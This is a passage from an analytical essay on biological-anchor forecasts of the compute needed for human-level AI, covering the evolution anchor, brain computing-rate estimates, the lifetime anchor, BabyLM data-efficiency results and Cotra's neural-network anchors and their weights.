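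So the measured gap runs from a clear win for evolution strategies to a disadvantage of four orders of magnitude or more per step, depending on the task and the starting point. None of these ratios can simply be divided into 1e41, for two reasons:

- Evolution didn't search over the connections of the brain one by one. It searched over genomes, and the human genome holds about 7.5e8 bytes. If the disadvantage is proportional to the number of things being varied, it would be nearer nine orders of magnitude than 14, and learning during the animal's lifetime did the rest.
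- An animal's fitness depends on its whole life, so the signal comes late and reflects a very large number of actions. This is the situation in which evolution strategies lose least to gradient methods. The gap could therefore be small in the search for a good learning algorithm, even if it is enormous in predicting text.

Engineers can also improve evolutionary search itself between experiments, whereas natural selection has no equivalent way to redesign its own procedure. Kaya and Hashemi, for example, halved the squared error for the same number of runs by scoring each noisy copy against the average of the others instead of running a second copy with the opposite noise. A factor of two is tiny compared with the savings Shulman and Bostrom had in mind.

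According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the forecaster Marius Hobbhahn gives the evolution anchor a weight of 3 percent, instead of Cotra's 10, because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. This seems sensible, since the experiments make it less likely that the requirement is anywhere near 1e41 FLOP, though they don't show how much lower it is.

### Mutations that a language model proposes

Evolutionary search doesn't have to use random changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs and asks a language model to improve some of the better ones. Ordinary code then runs and scores each new program, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes. The selection is still evolutionary, but *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the language model a mutation operator with knowledge of the subject.

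That knowledge can save a lot of search. If a program needs one particular ten-character change, and each character could be any of 100, there are 1e20 possible changes. Random search can succeed with far fewer attempts if partial changes also help, but often they don't. A language model that understands the program may propose the right change within a few attempts.

Researchers have since given the model more control over the search. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a lack of good ideas can limit the search, and got better results by having the system read the scientific literature first. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an AI agent runs the whole search and decides what to try next, whereas AlphaEvolve follows a fixed loop that people designed.

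These systems depend on two inputs that evolution lacked. One is the language model, which took a large training run to produce. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an AlphaEvolve-style system to look for grids of ones and zeros that avoid certain patterns, with no further training on the problem. The search took little compute partly because someone else had already trained the model. The other input comes from people. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer has to supply instructions for the task, a first program to improve, and an evaluator to score the results.

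An evaluator for general intelligence would be much harder to write than one that counts the ones in a grid. Program search therefore shows only that a search can avoid blind mutation, which supports the view that 1e41 is too high for an engineered search. It doesn't let us estimate the compute needed to find a human-level mind from scratch.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra's total covers the computation done by animals' nervous systems. Those animals also lived in a world with weather, food and predators, which nobody had to compute. Rerunning evolution on a computer would require a substitute for that world, and the total doesn't include the compute needed to run it.

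Ahuja and Schmidt collected several versions of this objection. Jennifer Lin argues that, besides neurons, a rerun needs a complex environment, a large enough space of possible brain designs to search, and bodies with senses and limbs to connect the brains to the environment. She doesn't expect the technology to be an obstacle, but thinks the simulation could take up a significant fraction of the compute. Ahuja and Schmidt also list estimates by Nuño Sempere that would add from 5e27 to at least 4e29 FLOP. The blogger meanderingmoose estimates that simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules would take 1e60 FLOP.

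Sempere's figures are minimums ("at least"), and adding them to 1e41 makes no visible difference. They are also too low to be realistic estimates of the compute needed to simulate the whole environment. Spread over 1e16 seconds, 4e29 FLOP is 4e13 FLOP/s, which a single good graphics card can deliver, and that card would have to simulate the surroundings of 1e21 worms.

We can better judge the objection by working out how much simulation the existing budget allows. If simulating the environment took as much computation as the nervous systems, 1e25 FLOP/s, the total would only double. The Earth's surface is about 5e14 square metres, so this is 2e10 FLOP/s per square metre, or 2e12 for a plot ten metres on each side. An ordinary graphics card can supply that much, and it is probably enough for a decent physics simulation of the plot. But the same budget allows only 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm's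 surroundings. If every worm needed surroundings detailed enough to take 1e11 FLOP/s, the total would rise by seven orders of magnitude to 1e48 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that a copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. Programs already learn by playing simple games or proving theorems in worlds that take very little computation to simulate. An engineer could design an environment that rewards abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight, and testing a brain might take far fewer operations than simulating its whole life. Using robot bodies in the real world would remove the need to simulate an environment, but evolution would then have to run at its natural speed, which could take millions of years.

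I don't think this reply fully restores the bound, because nobody has shown that a simple environment would be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and gave up.

Any answer would replace the compute evolution actually used with a guess about what it might have used, which defeats the purpose of the anchor.

### Why observers always find that evolution succeeded

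The bound could also fail because rerunning evolution might not produce human-level intelligence. Such intelligence evolved on Earth, but people could not have found themselves on a planet where it didn't. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which most planets with life produce intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10^1000 does. In both, every civilization would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet. If our universe is more like the second, repeating Earth's computation once would almost certainly produce nothing intelligent, and the compute required would be 1e41 FLOP multiplied by the huge number of attempts needed.

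This problem is specific to intelligence. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*. Bats and dolphins have sonar, which is good evidence that sonar isn't terribly hard to evolve, because people would be here to notice even if it had never appeared.

The conclusion depends on how people should reason from the fact that they are observers, which philosophers disagree about. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers in some reference class, such as all members of civilizations. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things equal, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

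Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because those rooms hold everyone if the coin landed heads but only 1 percent of people if it landed tails. If you also accept self-indication, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely, since it creates 100 times as many people. These two factors cancel, so the odds are even.

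Self-indication almost removes the objection when applied to evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more observers like us, so the hypothesis that it evolves easily gets a boost of up to 10^1000. We also observe that we arrived late in the Earth's history and see no aliens, which limits the boost, but self-indication still rules out extreme difficulty. Many people find this too convenient. The same reasoning makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as that idea starts with a nonzero probability.

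Self-sampling gives no such boost, so people who use it need evidence that the selection effect can't explain. One kind is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use, and so did crows and elephants. Any observers would find that their own lineage had evolved intelligence, but the selection effect doesn't explain why octopuses evolved these abilities too. Evolving a crow's abilities from a primitive nervous system is therefore probably not very hard.

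The evidence has gaps on both sides of that step. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and that design might have been a lucky one that happened to scale well. No other living species has reached human level either, so the last stretch could also be hard. (Humans may have prevented this by taking over the niche and killing off their closest competitors.)

Timing provides a second kind of evidence. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is then proportional to t^n. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it does so by time t_e, out of a habitable period t_0, is

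$$P = \left(\frac{t_e}{t_0}\right)^{n}$$

Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, with roughly 1.1 billion years left. If there were seven hard steps, 21 percent of successful planets would have succeeded this early, a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. With 20 steps, the share would be about 1 percent. There were probably no more than about seven hard steps, and at most one in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

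But this limits the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. Hanson imagines a burglar who has one hour to pick several locks. If people hear only about the successful burglaries, a lock that normally takes a million years to pick looks just like one that takes ten hours, because in every success the burglar opened it within the hour. A single hard step could in principle multiply the compute needed for evolution by any amount.

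Erdil allows for a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's total to as much as 1e47 FLOP, according to Ahuja and Schmidt. This is equivalent to running evolution on a million Earths to get one success. The allowance is reasonable if moderately bad luck is possible, but the timing evidence doesn't rule out a larger correction, and under the self-indication assumption the correction could be close to zero.

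Hard steps also matter only if the engineer has to repeat them. The origin of life and of complex cells may have taken extraordinary luck, but a computer doesn't need either. Shulman adds that some things, such as fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, are hard for evolution but much easier for people. Engineers can study nervous systems that already exist, so even a lucky design of early neurons might not be a serious obstacle.

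So 1e41 FLOP is an upper bound for an engineered search if the savings are larger than the omissions. With an artificial environment that takes little compute and Erdil's full correction, engineers would have to save six orders of magnitude. If every worm also needed its own detailed surroundings, they would have to save 13. Of the guessed savings, 5 orders would meet neither threshold, 10 would meet only the first, and 25 would meet both. Cotra gives a 10 percent chance that the requirement is above all the anchors. She thinks 25 percent would be defensible, but doesn't see how anyone could defend 50.

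## The brain's computing rate and a human lifetime of learning

Forecasters who start from one human brain instead of the whole animal kingdom multiply the brain's computing rate by the time it spends learning. This gives about 1e24 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's total for evolution. The time is easy to estimate, but the rate is hard because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how fast a computer would need to be to do what a brain does.

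### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because roboticists had already written programs that did similar work. Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

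The result depends on what "as large" means. Moravec scaled by volume, but he also put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion. Scaling by those counts would multiply the retina's rate by only 1,000, for a total of 1e12. (In the 1980s he did scale by neuron count and got 1e13, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.)

Kurzweil's best-known figure, from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), is 1e16 calculations per second for matching the brain's functions. He allowed 1e19 for simulating every neuron and connection.

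### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing rate. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the full investigation, and *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarizes the calculations.

| Method | Calculation | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
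|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Functional, from edge and motion detection in the retina | 1e9 per second × 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Functional, from neural networks that predict the retina's output | 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s × 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Functional, from image recognition | 1e10 FLOP/s, scaled up from part of the visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 |
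| Limit | 20 watts divided by the minimum energy for erasing bits | At most about 7e21 |
| Communication | Rate of signals between neurons × the usual ratio of computation to communication in supercomputers | 1e16 to 3e17 |

Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method, which counts how often spikes, the electrical impulses neurons send when they fire, reach synapses. One FLOP is enough for a simple model of how a spike affects the next neuron, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. The resulting range also allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for modelling when it fires. He expected learning to fit within the range too, and thought that processes such as slower chemical signals wouldn't add much. These are judgements, and some of the experts disagreed.

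The image-recognition estimate shows how heavily the functional method can rely on guesses. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, takes about 1e9 FLOP per picture, or 1e10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. If fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much and uses 1 percent of the visual cortex, which contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, the estimate for the whole brain is 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls both the 100 and the 1 percent "very made-up", though the result fits the mechanistic range.

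The limit method relies on a physical limit, Landauer's principle, which applies only to erasing bits, and a brain might do useful work with fewer erasures than a computer needs for the equivalent FLOP. Carlsmith still thought the FLOP requirement was unlikely to exceed this method's limit, partly because the other methods generally give lower numbers.

He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 1e21 FLOP/s. He compares the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for such a bridge, though a better design might need far fewer. So 1e15 FLOP/s is a central guess at a sufficient rate, and the minimum could be well below it.

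Besides FLOP/s, a computer needs memory and the bandwidth to read it. Carlsmith assumes that both are available in adequate amounts.

### Copying a brain and matching what it does

A detailed copy of a brain takes much more computation than a program that does the same tasks. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of simplified spiking neurons, 1e22 for the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, and 1e25 if the cells' metabolism matters too. The highest estimate is ten billion times Carlsmith's central value.

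Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares two ways a laptop can multiply two numbers. It can do so directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which is slower by orders of magnitude. He later added an example from video games in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023). The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Hobbyists' imperfect emulators ran its games well on 25-megahertz PCs, but a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz machine. The extra accuracy, which hardly any player would notice,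 therefore raised the required clock speed by a factor of more than 100.

On this basis, Byrnes treats 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound for running a human-level AI at human speed. He assumes 1e13 to 1e14 spikes through synapses per second and one FLOP for each. He expects that programming the brain's learning algorithm directly, instead of simulating neurons, would reduce the rate by perhaps another factor of 100, to between 1e11 and 1e12 FLOP/s. He acknowledges that he doesn't justify this factor, and the console example doesn't justify it either, because programmers understood the console and nobody yet understands the cortex. When he wrote, the median forecast for a similar question on the prediction site Metaculus was 3e17 FLOP/s.

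He first guessed that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information. After publication, he raised the figure to 100 gigabytes when a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books nearly word for word.

### From running a mind to training one

Human-level AI requires a trained program as well as fast hardware. In 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer already performed about 4e17 FLOP/s, 400 times Carlsmith's central value for the brain, but there was no program trained to human level to run on it. Training can take far more compute than running the trained program. According to figures Carlsmith cites, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

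Byrnes compares the computation used in training with the computation used in a year of work afterwards. By the time someone is a competent engineer of 20, their brain has done about 20 times the computation it does in one year on the job. Karnofsky estimates that the same ratio for AI is several hundred million. If the brain and the AI both run at 1e15 FLOP/s, a year of work takes about 3e22 FLOP, so a ratio of 20 implies roughly 6e23 FLOP of training and a ratio of 300 million implies about 1e31.

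Why people need so little training is unclear. Byrnes reports one explanation, from Carl Shulman among others, that humans die long before they have learned as much as a brain of their size could. Under the Chinchilla rule for training language models efficiently, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If 1e14 synapses are counted as parameters, that would take about 20 million years of reading at three tokens a second. Byrnes suspects there is some truth in this explanation but doubts that it's most of the answer, partly because people's skills seem to level off much sooner. He also sees no strong reason to expect a rule for language models to apply to the cortex.

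### A lifetime of learning: 1e24 FLOP

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, as the time from infancy to peak productivity:

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s would put the lifetime total between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP. The number of years counted matters much less, since counting only the first 16 would halve the total.

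Cotra didn't use 1e24 as her estimate of the training requirement. She moved the median up by about three orders of magnitude, to 1e27, for four reasons:

- Existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets. At human reading speed, GPT-3's training text would take about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar trained for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.
- She expected a transformative model to run on about ten times the brain's FLOP/s. A model that size would also have more parameters and so need more data, which adds about two orders of magnitude to training.
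- A brief comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts suggested that artifacts take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture. She thought of training as more like manufacturing a brain than like running one.
- Babies may be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. Researchers might have to find ways to build this in by trial and error, or give the model extra training to catch up.

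She in effect called the choice of three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrary" and spread the probability very widely around it. She ruled out everything below 1e23 FLOP and gave less weight to values up to 1e27 FLOP, reasoning that some company would probably have trained such a model already if so little compute were enough. This removed about 30 percent of the probability and put the median at about 1e28 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

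Even after these changes, Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 5 percent. It still implied a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough to train a transformative model in 2020, and she didn't believe that well-funded companies had overlooked such an opportunity. The anchor also conflicted with what she knew about training. For it to hold, either a model much smaller than the brain, with feedback every few seconds, would have to be enough, or a brain-sized model would have to learn from far less data than existing trends suggested. She saw no clear way to build such a data-efficient model within a few years.

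Her argument from the market depends on the assumption that companies knew what to buy. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes (2021) points out that nobody can use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, however cheap it would be to run. The argument is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the methods of 2020 could reach human level with 1e24 FLOP, but hardly any evidence against the claim that some undiscovered method could.

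### How much evolution supplied

The evolution total includes the search that produced the newborn brain. The lifetime total, 1e24 FLOP, assumes that brain's learning algorithm and inborn structure are already available, so it is an upper bound only for someone who has an equivalent of both.

The size of this omission depends on what evolution put in the brain. The genome limits how much that could be, since it holds 7.5e8 bytes, or 6e9 bits, while the brain has at least 1e14 synapses. That is at most one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Moravec contrasts this with insects, whose genomes are large enough to specify the connections of each of their hundred thousand neurons. He concludes that a human brain consists largely of regular structures that learning then shapes.

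Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), describing the cortex as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and has about 100 million repeating units. One brain design, which has evolved little since the split from chimpanzees, was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets, though natural selection could not have specifically prepared them for any of those tasks. He infers that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that researchers haven't found.

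A short description can be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes, but guessing it takes about 1e38 attempts. Similarly, the genome's size limits how much information evolution could have stored in it, but is little evidence of how much search evolution needed to find that information. Researchers who understood the underlying principle might be able to skip the search.

Some of the inborn information may specify what to learn as well as how to learn it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a proposal that evolution built many specialized cost functions, scores that train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs. In Byrnes's version, a separate steering subsystem guides a learning subsystem that starts out nearly blank. If this is right, engineers who copied only the cortex would still lack a part that evolution developed. Byrnes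 thinks a small team could work out the necessary settings and architecture by trial and error, but other researchers see the brain as full of finely tuned machinery that would take much longer to reproduce.

Byrnes's case that brain-like AI would need little compute rests on four assumptions: human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm, this algorithm differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, people could understand it, and they will eventually find it. Given all four, he argues that Cotra's upward shift is a mistake. A brain-like algorithm should need about as much experience as a brain, so the large amount of data GPT-3 needed is irrelevant. Carlsmith's rate also already includes the inefficiency of computers. At 5e9 FLOP per joule, 1e15 FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times what a brain uses. Adding three more orders of magnitude because artifacts are inefficient would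 raise this to 200 megawatts and count the same inefficiency twice.

The double-counting argument is persuasive even without the four assumptions, but it rebuts only Cotra's comparison with manufacturing. Her point about data still holds for anyone who trains ordinary neural networks. Byrnes also argued that the multiplier should be well below 1, because a programmer can replace a rhythm-generating circuit of, say, 30 neurons with a single line of code that computes a sine wave. He thought it plausible, meaning more than 25 percent likely, that training would cost less than $10 million.

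By 2025 he expected training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for the language models of 2022. With PaLM's 2.5e24 FLOP as the baseline, that is 2.5e21 FLOP, about a four-hundredth of the lifetime figure. An RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming card that performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s, would take roughly a year to do this much computation.

A commenter objected that the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions, and Byrnes agreed that he was arguing only for what follows from them. He added that if the third assumption failed, and the algorithm were too complicated for people to work out, developers would need an automated search through many candidate algorithms. That search would require compute in addition to the compute for a lifetime of learning. The estimate would then move back towards the estimate based on evolution, by an amount nobody can calculate.

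### Training runs above 1e24 FLOP

PaLM's training compute passed the lifetime figure in 2022, but the model did not transform the economy. This refutes the idea that 1e24 FLOP is enough with whatever method is available, and counts against any forecast that treats a lifetime of computation as a threshold for human-level AI.

PaLM's training run doesn't rule out a method that needs only 1e24 FLOP. Children grow into adults on roughly that much computation, if Carlsmith's rate is right, and PaLM's developers didn't use a child's learning algorithm. The run also doesn't test Cotra's adjusted median of 1e28 FLOP, which is 4,000 times PaLM's training compute.

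Many of the leading models of 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP in training, well inside the range that Cotra marked down as too good to be true, and they are far more capable than PaLM. But she marked that range down for the methods of 2020, and these models use better ones. Their success is evidence that the compute requirement is lower with current methods than with those of 2020. It doesn't show that people have found anything like the brain's way of learning, since these models still train on vastly more text than a child hears.

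### Learning from as many words as a child hears

Researchers have begun to test how much a model can learn from a human amount of language. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. An English-speaking child hears about 100 million words by age 12, according to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026). Ordinary language models train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), so they get at least 10,000 times as many words as the child.

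The standard training text only partly resembles the language a child encounters. Speech directed at children makes up 28.4 million of its 100 million words, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). Much of the rest comes from children's books, film subtitles and a simplified version of Wikipedia. Teams may substitute other text if they stay within the word limit.

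The BabyLM Challenge limits the number of words in a model's training data but doesn't cap FLOP. After the 2024 round, the organizers found that models trained with more compute tended to score higher. They considered it implausible that a child hears every sentence hundreds of times, so from 2025 they limited models on the leaderboard to about ten passes through the data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some 2025 entries still beat the best of earlier years, and that more training compute didn't always bring a higher score. Better training methods account for some of the gains. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the winner in one 10-million-word category was trained to fill in hidden words, with the choice of which words to hide changing during training.

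Choshen and colleagues decided against a compute limit partly because the entries probably don't use more computation than a child has available. A rough calculation supports this. GPT-2 Small, one of the challenge's standard models, has about 124 million parameters. Ten passes through 100 million words come to about 1.3 billion tokens, so training takes about 1e18 FLOP by the 6ND rule. A brain at 1e15 FLOP/s does about 4e23 FLOP in 12 years, nearly 400,000 times as much. These small models therefore can't show how much a learner with a child's compute could learn from the number of words a child hears.

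Children also see, touch and talk back, which might explain why they need fewer words. So far the challenge's results offer little support for this. No entry that trained on images as well as text beat the organizers' baselines, and no entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only ones. But few teams tried either approach, and captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's surroundings.

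Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested more directly how far extra compute can make up for missing data. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and increased the training compute. The usual approach, repeating the data and enlarging the model, soon failed because the models began to memorize the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on new text than one with 600 million.

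The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. The error then fell steadily with size, following

$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where N is the number of parameters in billions. However large the model, its error would stay above 3.43. The second remedy was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size, and with settings tuned for the purpose, the estimated limit for a very large group was 3.27.

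This takes a lot of extra computation. The Chinchilla rule would pair 200 million tokens with a 10-million-parameter model and one pass through the data, which takes about 1.2e16 FLOP. The 1.4-billion-parameter model made eight passes, which comes to 1.3e19 FLOP, more than 1,000 times as much. Running the trained model doesn't have to take that much more computation. When Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, it kept 83 percent of the improvement.

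They estimate that if both the size and the number of models grew without limit, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do equally well. They got a larger gain when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. A group of models trained on 4 billion tokens beat the default method with 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold reduction in data.

Those savings are substantial for a developer who is running out of text, but they close only a small part of the gap with people. A 5.17-fold gain makes 200 million tokens equivalent to about a billion, which is a thousandth of a trillion. So, at least with the techniques Kim and colleagues tried, more compute alone doesn't let ordinary neural networks learn as much as a child does from the same number of words. Reaching human level with the lifetime anchor's 1e24 FLOP requires a better learning algorithm. Without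 one, developers need more data and therefore more training compute.

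## A brain-sized network trained with the methods of 2020

Developers who lack the brain's learning algorithm can still train an ordinary neural network on far more experience than a person ever gets. Cotra's three neural network anchors, which carry 65 percent of the weight in her forecast, estimate how much compute this would take for a network about as powerful as a human brain. Their medians span seven orders of magnitude, almost entirely because they assume different horizon lengths. The horizon length is how much experience a learner needs before it gets one useful signal about how well it did.

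### From a brain to a training run

Cotra calculates training compute as

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI explains that for a language model this amount of data is three or four words, however fast the hardware runs. H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The last term, KP^α, is the number of samples the model needs, each one horizon long.

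Cotra set F at 1e16, ten times her figure for the brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient than biological ones. To get P from F, she estimated how many FLOP a network performs per parameter per subjective second. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs. She thought 0.1 to 10 runs per subjective second would be enough, since a synapse passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, and people read about four words a second and take a quarter of a second to react. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which puts P at 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

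Her worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, based on how much data existing models needed. With a horizon of 3.2e4 seconds, or 8.8 hours, the calculation goes as follows:

- The model needs 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14 samples. That is roughly two for every parameter.
- At 8.8 hours each, the samples add up to 2e19 subjective seconds, or 650 billion years of experience.
- At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, training takes about 2e35 FLOP.

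A horizon of 32 seconds would reduce this to 2e32 FLOP, and a horizon of one year would raise it to 2e38.

These three horizons are the midpoints of Cotra's short, medium and long ranges, but she reports lower medians of about 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38 FLOP. This is likely partly because her model multiplies whole probability distributions, and if some of these are lopsided, the median of the product can differ from the product of the medians. Rounding probably explains the rest. The midpoints are 1,000 times apart, so the medians should be too, but hers are about 3,000 times apart. Epoch AI lists 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37 for the same anchors. Both sets would fit underlying values of 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 if Cotra rounded the first down and the last up, and Epoch AI did the opposite.

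### Why a model might need years of feedback

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Her case for a horizon of years starts from the fact that neural networks need much more experience than people do. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would take over unfamiliar jobs or do original research. She doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, and thought they would more likely need meta-learning, which means training a model until it becomes a good learner itself.

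Natural selection probably gave animals their ability to learn, over generations that each lasted months or years. Telling which of two similar models learns better might also take months or years of experience. Cotra pictured many copies of an agent competing and cooperating in simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. Alternatively, a model might spend years writing a novel or proving a theorem before anyone graded the result.

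She checked this idea against what models could do in 2020, using the example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do, with a horizon of one hour. She assumed it would need at least 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, which puts it between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size. By the formula, training it would take 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at the prices she assumed, so she was not surprised that nobody had built one.

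### Fewer parameters, taken from the genome

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F and the horizon of years but replaces P with 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution produced large brains by searching over compact genomes, and perhaps engineers could search a similarly small space. Cotra reports a median of about 3e33 FLOP. Her central inputs, with a horizon of about five years, again give a higher figure, 4e34 FLOP.

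Taken literally, this requires an architecture in which each parameter controls millions of operations per second instead of about 30. Cotra was quite sceptical that researchers could design one quickly. Such an architecture would save so much training compute that researchers would probably have used one already if it were easy to design, and nobody knew whether ordinary training methods could search the space of such models.

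She found another reading more plausible, in which developers would train an ordinary network mostly on short tasks, and the genome would indicate how many long samples they had to add. By her formula, 7.5e8 parameters need about 2e10 samples, 1/30,000 as many as the full network needs. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so on this reading, learning to learn video games should have taken only about 3e23 FLOP, or under $3 million. Researchers had tried meta-learning and had not got that far.

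### How Cotra combined the anchors

The table shows the weights Cotra gave to the possibility that each anchor best describes the minimum requirement with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Horizon | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | – | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
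| Long-horizon network | 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | – | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | – | 10% |

She regarded the long-horizon network as the "naive default", which assumes that developers find no shortcut to skills that unfold over months or years. She gave an 80 percent chance that it or something needing less compute would work, and could see someone putting the chance at one in three, but not much lower. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected shortcuts to cut a horizon of months by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which seemed easier than cutting it by 100,000 or more.

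Before combining the distributions, Cotra reduced the probability of low compute requirements in each one, as she had for the lifetime anchor. The lower limit of 1e23 FLOP is AlphaStar's training compute, which had cost only about $1 million. Between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, the share of probability she kept rose evenly with each order of magnitude, so 1e25 FLOP kept half of its original probability. The short-horizon distribution lost about 10 percent of its probability, and the genome, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution distributions lost less than 5 percent each.

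The last 10 percent of the probability has no distribution of its own, because biology offers no basis for estimating how far above 1e41 FLOP the requirement might be. Cotra assumed that in this case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

The weights are judgements, as she acknowledged, and without the longer horizons most of the probability would fall on amounts of compute several orders of magnitude lower. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found her treatment of task length the most contentious part of the analysis. Some considered it too conservative, and he agreed with them.

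### The assumptions behind the price

Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020 and two to five years of work on the problem. She forecast later improvements separately. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she underestimated the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in efficiency.

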